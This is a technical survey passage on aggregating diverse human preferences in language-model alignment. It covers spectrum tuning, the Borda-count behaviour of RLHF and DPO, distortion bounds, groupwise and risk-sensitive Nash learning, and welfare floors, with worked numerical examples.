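Spectrum tuning trains a model without rewards. Sorensen, Newman and their co-workers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems in a given format and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a survey. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it.

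Scoring a model's predictions by log loss preserves variety. If 70% of people answer yes and the model gives yes a probability $q$, its expected loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=0.7$. A model that maximised the expected number of matching answers would say yes every time.

The table shows the average number of different valid answers in 100 attempts across the three model families.

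| What the model sees | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

In the first row, the pretrained models did worst because they often did not perform the intended task, and fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. Instruction tuning made the answers reliable but repetitive. Spectrum tuning combined validity and variety better, with over 60% of answers valid and about half of those distinct. It also matched target distributions significantly better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one.

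Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on ordinary tests of ability, and they often fail to follow precise requests such as "in five words". The researchers suggest that giving the single best answer and covering many answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

Ali and colleagues tested whether it matters how developers combine conflicting ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and the raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

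| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that including more perspectives improves safety.

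The table supports a narrower conclusion. Averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, so the experiment is mainly evidence against discarding minority ratings. The mean of 2, 2 and 5 is 3, which still reflects the person who chose 5, whereas a majority vote gives 2. The methods also differed in the amount of training data, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many examples and keeping only unanimous ones discards most of the data. The experiment measured the toxicity of single responses, which the models generated without any randomness, so it can't show whether they retained a range of views.

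The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, less than half the gap between averaging and majority voting.

### Popular mistakes

If 10% of a population believes that a vaccine is poisonous, a model that matches the population will give that answer in one conversation out of ten. In their roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues concede that distributional pluralism repeats common views even when they are harmful. They suggest allowing only answers within a window of reasonableness, which would exclude the claim about the vaccine. But whoever draws the boundary will decide which disagreements the model represents.

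Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often while limiting the loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak in practice. On their least disputed dataset, any reward model must disagree with a randomly chosen annotator at least 16% of the time. Even if the initial calibration error is only 0.0001, one setting of the theorem removes only models that disagree more than 86% of the time, and allows the error to rise to 0.068. A stricter cut-off would allow a larger error. For highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but they warn that neutral wording can hide its own biases.

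Distributional pluralism is better suited to describing a population than to answering questions that need a correct answer, such as whether to vaccinate a child. When piloting a survey, for example, a researcher needs to know how often people hold a mistaken belief, so a model that corrected people's answers would be useless.

### When only one action is possible

A chatbot can describe three policies on car-free streets, but the city can adopt only one. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences is useful when a system has to choose an action. The roadmap also rules out random variation where an organisation needs tight control over a model's behaviour, as in customer support.

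Choosing at random in proportion to support is hard to defend in such cases. Suppose 60% of people want A and 40% want B, and each person gets 1 if their choice wins and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A gives an average of 0.6. Tossing a fair coin gives everyone an expected score of 0.5, which is the best result under max-min. Choosing in proportion to support gives an average of 0.52 and an expected score of 0.4 for the minority, so it does worse than A on the average and worse than the coin on the minimum. Someone who favours this method has to value proportionality for its own sake.

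### Giving people the views they already hold

Steerable pluralism avoids imposing one view on everybody, but it may leave people with an assistant that always agrees with them. Halpern and colleagues worry that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers and deepen polarisation, which is one reason they prefer a few reward models to one for each user. A small set limits how closely a model can fit each person, but a user can still choose the same political viewpoint every day. They measured how well their reward models matched annotators, so we can't tell from their results what happens to users' opinions over time.

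The concern is stronger for political questions than for requests about format or diet. A user who wants short answers, or a vegetarian who wants suitable recipes, loses little by always getting them. On a political question, a model could follow the user's stated priority and still describe the main objections to it, which would combine steerable and Overton pluralism.

### The conflict with penalising disagreement

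Penalties on disagreement work directly against distributional pluralism. Suppose the residents who are split 50–30–20 over car-free streets each give a 9 to an answer that argues for their own position and a 3 to one that argues for another. They all give a noncommittal answer a 5.

| Answer | Mean | Mean minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Expand with exemptions | 4.8 | 3.4 |
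| Keep current access | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Noncommittal | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The average objective favours broad expansion in every conversation. The penalty instead favours the noncommittal answer every time, so all three positions disappear. DARC, which also favours responses that raters agree on, can have the same effect. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that neither broad agreement nor better results for the worst-off group necessarily preserves the distribution of views. They recommend reporting any change in that distribution alongside the intended benefit.

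With Overton pluralism there may be no conflict. If everyone gives a 7 to an answer that fairly sets out all three positions, that answer has both the highest mean and no spread. Steerable pluralism changes which disagreements matter. If a user asks for an answer that puts disabled access first, other residents' priorities are irrelevant, but disagreement about whether the answer serves disabled people still deserves a penalty.

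Disagreement between reward models is harder to interpret. Penalising it makes sense in an ordinary ensemble, where it indicates error, but would defeat the purpose of a calibrated set, where it is supposed to represent people's differing views. But people's choices also contain error. If the true split is 63–37 and only four people judge a pair, chance alone gives the observed share an expected squared error of 0.058. A reward model that learns what earlier ones missed may therefore pick up random mistakes as well as a neglected point of view. Asking the same people again would help distinguish them, because firm preferences should recur more often than careless clicks.

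## Whether current training achieves the average it aims at

Training on pairwise comparisons can favour a response with lower average utility, although much of the criticism of the average objective assumes that training maximises the average. Suppose 60% of people value response X at 1 and response Y at 0.9, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. The mean is 0.6 for X and 0.94 for Y. If people always choose the response they value more, they choose X in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons scores X 0.41 points higher. Training then favours X, even though the majority values it only 0.1 more than Y and the minority values it 1 less.

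Max-min would correct this mistake, because the worst-off group gets 0 from X and 0.9 from Y. A penalty on spread would also correct it, but so would an accurate estimate of the mean. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many failures come from bad measurement. Developers can fix those by improving the data or the estimator while keeping the average as their goal. The case for a distributional objective rests on the failures that would remain even if the mean were estimated exactly.

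### Training follows the average win rate

The reward model goes wrong here because it has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It also includes a rater's passing mistakes and the instructions that the rater was following. They prove that a reward model with unlimited data, and the freedom to give each response any score, ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule takes its name from the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here, the count is a response's average win rate,

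$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of responses that appear in the comparisons.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to any one score $r(y)$ makes no difference to the loss, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]=B(y)$$

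The predicted average win rate of each response therefore equals its actual one. Since the predicted rate rises with $r(y)$, a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score. Ernst Zermelo found the same equation in 1929 while working out how to rank players in a tournament. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO favours responses in the same order.

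A comparison between two responses shows which one someone prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. For a minority, being able to afford college may depend on that information. Mentioning the grants has the higher average utility, but the chatbot learns to leave them out because most users prefer that.

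The Borda count agrees with average utility if people's differences from the mean utility of each response are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Differences caused by ordinary carelessness roughly meet this condition. It fails when one response divides people more than another, as X does.

In a test with artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave most responses a fixed utility, but made the top fifth worth either twice their average or nothing, with equal probability. Under the Borda count, a response with a mean utility of 0.9 ranks the same as one always worth 0.4. The reward model's learned scores closely matched the Borda count.

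The Borda count can also favour mediocre answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4 and a short one at 0, another third feel the reverse, and the rest value both at 0. Everyone values a medium summary at 1. The long and short summaries each have a mean value of 1.33, but the medium one wins 50.3% of comparisons against each and so ranks first. Some of the blandness that critics blame on averaging may come from this effect, which maximising the true average would remove.

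Even with unlimited data, the ranking depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose half of people value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean. It also has the highest Borda count if the third response makes up 2% of the comparison pool, but at 4% the first response has the highest count. Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using estimates of how different groups valued the options. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 306 questions, about a fifth of the total, and the top option in 136.

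Language models make this problem worse by producing many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity.

Real reward models are also limited because one set of parameters determines every score. According to the same survey, a linear reward model can rank response A above response B even when every annotator prefers B. B must then have the higher mean, and no view about fairness would justify ranking it lower.

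### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A response that divides people should get a wide range. More data won't make that range vanish, because it represents real differences between judgements.

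They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Raters had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input didn't include which standard applied. The table shows how often each model rated a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. It also shows how often each model's ratings matched people's judgments of which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

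| Reward model | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, both, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected that the combined data mixed two standards. The responses themselves explained 63% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 53% in the harmlessness data, but only 41% when the two were combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning even without knowing its cause.

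Ranking by the predicted mean did worse on harmful answers than ordinary training. The improvement came from ranking by the 1% quantile, which penalises a response if it might be bad by either standard. The version with a mean and standard deviation showed the same pattern but improved less. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for being cautious about disagreement than for estimating the average better. It tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

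Predicting a range can't solve the problem of X and Y, because the only evidence in that case is a 60% win rate, which fits many combinations of means and spreads. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

### How much average utility can be lost

People in that proof always choose the response they value more. Real people are less consistent, and how often they choose one response over another gives some information about how much more they value it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose.

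The opening example depends on people almost never making mistakes. At $\beta=5$, the majority would choose X only 62% of the time, because they barely prefer it, and the minority would choose Y 99% of the time. X would then win only 38% of comparisons, and training would correctly favour Y. X wins most comparisons only when $\beta$ is above about 16, where someone choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 would pick the wrong one about once in ten million times.

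To see how bad the loss can get with more realistic people, Gölz and colleagues calculate each method's distortion. This is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method achieves, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that a policy trained on people's true utilities could be twice as good on average. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

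$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, achieves exactly this. For RLHF and DPO without a KL penalty, the researchers prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number. They also show that for large $\beta$ the true figure is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the optimum.

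| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people's choices are noisy, training comes close to the best achievable average even in the worst case. This guarantee becomes weak when people choose so consistently that a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

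The proof replaces the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\Big(\tfrac14u-\ell v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

where $\tfrac14$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. The right-hand side is linear, so averaging it over a population leaves only average utilities. Let $W^*$ be the highest achievable average and $W_N$ the average under Nash learning. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. This gives $0\le\tfrac14W_N-\ell W^*$, and therefore $W^*/W_N\le 1/(4\ell)$, which is the formula above. RLHF needs the inequality twice, because the Borda count compares each response with the whole pool instead of directly with the best one.

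Some loss is unavoidable because very different preferences can produce the same win rates. Suppose $\beta=5$ and 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. But every response, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. With slightly different group sizes, the split is exactly even, and a method that uses only one choice per person can't identify the special response better than chance.

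### Comparisons that don't match the model's responses

The KL penalty can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with $\beta$. In an example with $\beta=10$ and three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, one person in 5,000 values $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, so the average utility of $a$ is about 500 times that of $b$. If nearly every comparison involves $c$, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend on how often they beat $c$. Both almost always lose, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the minority who prefer it, so it gets the higher score. If the reference policy also hardly ever produces $c$, the penalty keeps the new policy away from $c$, and the new policy favours $b$ over $a$. Nash learning avoids this error because it uses the direct comparisons between $a$ and $b$, even if they are rare.

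Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses people compared and the distribution the reference policy produces. When the two distributions match and developers clip extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, within a constant factor of the optimum. Otherwise the loss depends on the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions, so it stays moderate unless they are very different. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the later one considerably narrows the earlier warning. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference policy's own responses risks much less distortion than one who reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

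The same bias can affect evaluation. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices. It shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking may therefore depend on which models it pairs, and that the top model may not be the most useful on average.

### A guarantee for every group

In October 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* extended the Nash guarantee from the whole population to many groups at once. Its method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), suits assistants with user accounts, because they have some information about who is asking. It needs a list of groups, which may overlap, along with each user's memberships and one comparison per user.

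GLHF keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group. It gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' distributions, and updates all of those distributions after each comparison the user makes. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single distribution for that group, is at most the Nash figure. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

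The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members want similar things. Suppose the members' favourite responses are worth 0.82 to them on average, and the best single distribution of responses for the group is worth 0.80. At $\beta=5$, the general bound guarantees an average of only 0.32, while the bound for like-minded groups guarantees 0.77.

The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, divided into six overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and expertise. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with 16 different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The algorithms received only simulated comparisons, and the researchers used the ratings to measure utility. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group.

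| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the small coffee experiment, which used human ratings, the two methods that ignored groups raised the population's average but left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample, so the size of the effect might differ for other groups.

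GLHF does well partly because it can give different people different responses. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any single distribution over answers gives users what they want half the time on average, while a policy that knows who is asking can give every user the answer they want. Varying the response doesn't help with a decision that applies to everybody, such as whether to close a street to cars.

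### Estimating the mean without knowing who chose

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a fix that needs no information about users, and starts by identifying the people ordinary training underweights. If utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences are normally distributed, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's preferences, weighting each person by the average variance of their choices. Someone whose choices split 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, while someone who chooses the same way 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01. The second person has stronger preferences but gets about a twenty-fifth of the first person's weight.

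The proposed estimator finds the scores that contradict the fewest recorded choices, rather than those that make the choices most probable. It recovers the ranking by mean utility if people's preferences are symmetric around the mean, meaning that for each person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this symmetry, the vote between two responses with equal means splits evenly, and raising one response's mean gives it a majority. The majority therefore always favours the response with the higher mean.

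In a test with 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of responses, the estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true average preferences from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs they ranked differently fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated preferences weren't symmetric, so the method can help even when its assumption fails. It also beat the clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF, even though clustering uses extra information about which choices came from the same person. The guaranteed bound on the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

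But the estimator doesn't solve the problem of X and Y. With only two responses, contradicting the fewest choices means siding with the majority, so the estimator would favour X, as RLHF does. It would also side with the majority in an example the paper uses to criticise RLHF, in which 70% of people slightly prefer an option and 30% strongly reject it. If the slight preference is 1 point and the strong one is 10 points, the option averages −2.3 points but wins 51% of comparisons. Symmetry rules out small, intense minorities like this one, which are the kind that critics of averaging worry about most.

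### Asking the same person twice

Since firm preferences recur more reliably than random choices, repeated questions can show how strongly people disagree. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct DPO. If $\Delta$ is a person's utility difference between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ is its mean across people, the win rate is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

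Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The corrected version needs pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate the variance, but the two comparisons can be of different responses. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses with lower average utility than the alternatives. The correction reversed this, and making it stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy even closer to the optimum.

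The correction is only approximate. To recover the best policy exactly, Shirali and colleagues need someone from every type of user to judge every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person chooses $y_2$ over $y_1$ are $e^{\Delta}$. If each type judges independently, the odds that all of them choose $y_2$, rather than all choosing $y_1$, are the product

$$\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}$$

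The unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the sum of the utility differences, which is the number of types times the mean.

In the opening example, three types of user prefer X by 0.1 and two prefer Y by 1. At $\beta=1$, all five types choose Y 5.5 times as often as they all choose X, so this method correctly picks Y. But they agree only about 7% of the time, and the method discards all other cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every case where people disagree.

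In a test on Llama-3-8B with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, medium or short texts, the trained policy's agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the training data came from drawing new judgements of each pair until all three types agreed. Simulated users can do this for free, but paying real people to do it would be expensive.

A more practical option is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know each person's type and pay for the extra models. Halpern and colleagues list less demanding alternatives, such as asking people to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to choose. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how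 many people hold each set of preferences.

### What a correct average leaves open

These repairs use the consistency of people's choices to measure how much they care, although comparisons can't separate the two. A developer could therefore estimate the model's mean perfectly and still give too much influence to people who choose more carefully but don't have stronger preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because a few people with extreme views might outweigh everyone else. RLHF gives some protection against this because it discounts the intensity of preferences.

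Even without these problems, choosing the option with the highest mean can leave some people with nothing. Suppose 90% of people value X at 1 and Y at 0.8, while 10% value X at 0 and Y at 0.8. X has the higher mean, 0.9 against 0.8, and a better estimator would not change that. Max-min and CVaR over the worst-served tenth of people both favour Y. Harsanyi's theorem supports X if the scores are utilities on a common scale with equal weights, so the disagreement is about values.

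Halpern and colleagues give a case in which two responses have the same average utility. One gives everyone a utility of 2, while the other gives 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The product of utilities is higher for the equal response. A single comparison per person can't show which response is more equal, so better data matter at least as much to egalitarians as to defenders of the average.

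Once a developer knows each person's preferences, protecting a minority adds little complexity to the optimisation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that if utilities are linear in a response's features, a single vector can summarise a policy's effect on everybody's welfare. Maximising the average is then a linear problem, and limits on how much any person or group may lose are additional linear constraints. In the example with X and Y, requiring an expected utility of at least 0.4 for everyone produces a policy that gives each response half the time, with a mean utility of 0.85.

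Shirali and colleagues reject max-min for a different reason. They prove that if developers know utilities only from comparisons, a weighted sum is the only way to combine them that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the data. This supports the average when developers have only comparisons, but it doesn't show that the average is fair. The researchers call the choice a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

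Rare failures are a separate problem because the distortion bounds assume unlimited comparisons among a fixed list of responses. A response a model gives once in a million conversations will probably never reach a rater, so its score depends on how well the reward model generalises from other responses. A method that recovers average utility perfectly for the responses people have compared may still be badly wrong for a response this rare.

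## What distributional objectives cost in average performance

Some of the methods described so far improved the tail and the average at the same time. With exact training, that would be impossible. Let $M(\pi)$ be the mean score of a policy, let $\pi_M$ be the available policy with the highest mean, and let $\pi_D$ be the policy that a distributional objective selects from the same set. Then

$$M(\pi_D)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}M(\pi)\;=\;M(\pi_M)$$

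because $\pi_D$ is one of the policies over which the maximum is taken. The two means are equal only if $\pi_D$ also happens to maximise the mean.

This argument assumes exact maximisation, with the same score and the same set of policies for both objectives. Experiments rarely meet all three conditions, so training on a tail objective can achieve a higher average score than ordinary training without contradicting the argument.

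### How experiments can find no cost

Ordinary training may not reach the highest possible average performance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it samples that response. As bad responses become rarer, the algorithm samples fewer of them and progress slows.

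They demonstrated this by having DistilGPT2, a very small language model, continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Such short outputs let them calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar term. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their method, RePULSe, kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward as the ordinary methods.

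RePULSe trains a second language model to find low-scoring responses, then makes those responses less likely in the main model. It aims to sample them in proportion to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$. Lowering the log-probability of such samples follows the gradient of entropic risk, so for each prompt the method in effect maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+c\,\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta r}\big]\Big)$$

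where $c$ sets the weight on caution. The exact maximiser of this sum can't have a higher mean than the exact maximiser of $\mathbb{E}[r]$. But the mean barely registers what RePULSe improves, because the bad responses are already so rare.

In this case the tail and the mean improve together. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so the researchers gave it half as many updates as the other methods. They write that methods for suppressing bad outputs typically lower average performance, and they present RePULSe as a better trade-off.

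An inaccurate reward model can also obscure how much average performance is lost. People preferred the responses that DARC selected, even though those responses had slightly lower average scores from the reward model. A cautious objective can also act as a regulariser, which keeps training from exploiting quirks of the reward. For example, RVPO's clearest advantage over averaging came at the end of training, after the averaging method's test scores had collapsed.

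The KL penalty is another reason the trained score can differ from the reported one. Suppose one policy has a mean reward of 5.0 and a penalty of 0.5, while another has a mean reward of 5.2 and a penalty of 0.9. The first is better by the objective that RLHF maximises, 4.5 against 4.3, but a comparison of rewards alone would favour the second. A fair comparison therefore needs policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy.

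### The price of a welfare floor

When groups want different things, helping the worst-off lowers the average score even if training is perfect. Suppose 80% of users are in a majority and 20% in a minority. Response A scores 10 for the majority and 2 for the minority, response B scores 8 and 6, and response C scores 2 and 10. The policy can mix the three responses.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Mean |
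|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Half A, half B | 9 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Always B | 8 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 90% B, 10% C | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 80% B, 20% C | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

These policies lie on the frontier, where no other mixture gives the minority as much without lowering the mean. Lowering the mean by the first 0.8 points gives the minority 4 more points, but lowering it by another 0.8 adds only 0.8. Max-min gives up all 1.6 points of mean. A developer who stopped at B would get most of the minority's gain with half the loss in mean.

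A welfare floor lets the developer choose such a stopping point. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* sets out the problem of maximising average welfare $\sum_n w_nU_n$ while keeping each person's welfare $U_n$ at or above a floor $b_n$. The solution also maximises

$$\sum_n (w_n+\eta_n)\,U_n,\qquad \eta_n\ge 0$$

where the multiplier $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone whose welfare is above their floor. If $V$ is the highest average that the floors allow, then $\partial V/\partial b_n=-\eta_n$ wherever the derivative exists. The multiplier is therefore the price of a floor, measured in average welfare.

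The same formulas apply to groups. In the example, the minority's multiplier is 0.2 for floors between 2 and 6. This raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.4, so A and B both score 8.8 and the policy can mix them. For floors between 6 and 6.8, the multiplier is 1, and B and C both score 13.6. A floor's multiplier never falls as that floor rises, because $V$ is concave in the floors.

In the paper's preference data from 2,387 people, maximising the average left some people worse off than choosing responses at random would have. Floors on each person's welfare prevented this, but raising them reduced mean welfare further, because of the few people whose floors were binding.

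Some of that loss in average performance may come from errors in estimating what those people want. The estimates used about 57 comparisons per person. When the researchers randomly split each person's data in two and used each part to estimate how that person's participation affected everyone else, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. A large estimated effect can therefore mean that someone has unusual preferences or that the data about them are poor.

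A developer can also directly limit how much average performance is lost. Under a rule called public spirit, a person must accept a loss if $(1-\gamma)$ times the loss is no more than $\gamma$ times the gain in average welfare. Moving from B to A lowers the minority's outcome by 4 points and raises the mean by 0.8, so the rule allows the move only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.83.

All this assumes that training reaches the frontier, which it may not. *APPA* (2026) trained language models to match the opinions of groups in several countries. Training on the lowest group's reward gave fairly equal results, but in the tests the worst-served group did better under an adaptive way of combining the rewards.

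### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) claim in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a cautious version of Nash learning from human feedback achieves "robustness without a performance tax". In ordinary Nash learning, each of two policies maximises its average win rate against the other.

Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against everything the opponent produces. Another wins 90% of the time against half of the opponent's responses and 30% against the other half. Both average 60%. A risk-sensitive game replaces the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure $\rho$:

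$$v(y)=\rho_{\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

With CVaR at 25%, the first response is worth 0.6 and the second 0.3.

The theory covers convex risk measures. When higher payoffs are better, a measure is convex if raising payoffs never lowers its value, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to its value, and the value of a blend of two payoffs is at least the same blend of their values. The paper's definition mixes the sign conventions for gains and losses. CVaR and entropic risk are both convex, although entropic risk isn't coherent.

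Both policies also pay the usual KL penalty. At equilibrium,

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi^*$ is also the opponent used to calculate $v$.

Nash learning can train a policy against itself because the two players' win rates always add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. With risk measures, the two players' values no longer always add up to one. For example, if a fair coin decides who wins, CVaR at 50% is 0 for both players, and the sum is 0.

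Self-play still works because both players rank responses in the same way. The second player's payoff for a response $a$ is $-P(y'\succ a)$, which equals $P(a\succ y')-1$. By the condition on constants, the second player values every response at 1 less than the first player does. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so both players have the same best reply to any opponent. A single policy playing against itself can therefore reach the equilibrium, and the developer doesn't have to train two language models.

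Training compares pairs of responses and adjusts the policy until the change in their log odds equals the difference in $v$ divided by $\tau$. In the example above, the two responses differ by 0.3 under CVaR, so with $\tau=0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the steadier response by $e^3\approx20$. If training used the average instead of CVaR, the odds would not change.

Horwitz and colleagues prove that training converges to a unique equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion that the risk measure introduces. Otherwise, training may cycle. Training with a more cautious objective also takes more data. For CVaR, their bound on the number of comparisons grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ can require four times as many comparisons.

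The algorithm also has to sample several of the opponent's responses. With only one, CVaR and entropic risk both equal the single observed win rate, so training becomes risk-neutral. With a few, the estimate of entropic risk is still too high on average. The researchers propose keeping a running estimate of this error and subtracting it, which reduced the squared error about fiftyfold in a small artificial game with 15 samples per step.

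Even with exact training, caution would lower the average win rate in this game. Suppose the players choose among four styles of answer. Three are distinctive, and each always beats one of the other two and always loses to the other. The fourth is bland and wins 45% of the time against each distinctive style. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy uses the three distinctive styles equally often and never uses the bland one. If the players instead use CVaR for the worst third of opponents' responses, there is an equilibrium in which they choose the bland style 89% of the time. That policy wins 45.6% of its comparisons with the Nash policy. No policy can win more than half of its comparisons with the Nash policy, which is the inequality at the start of this section applied to win rates.

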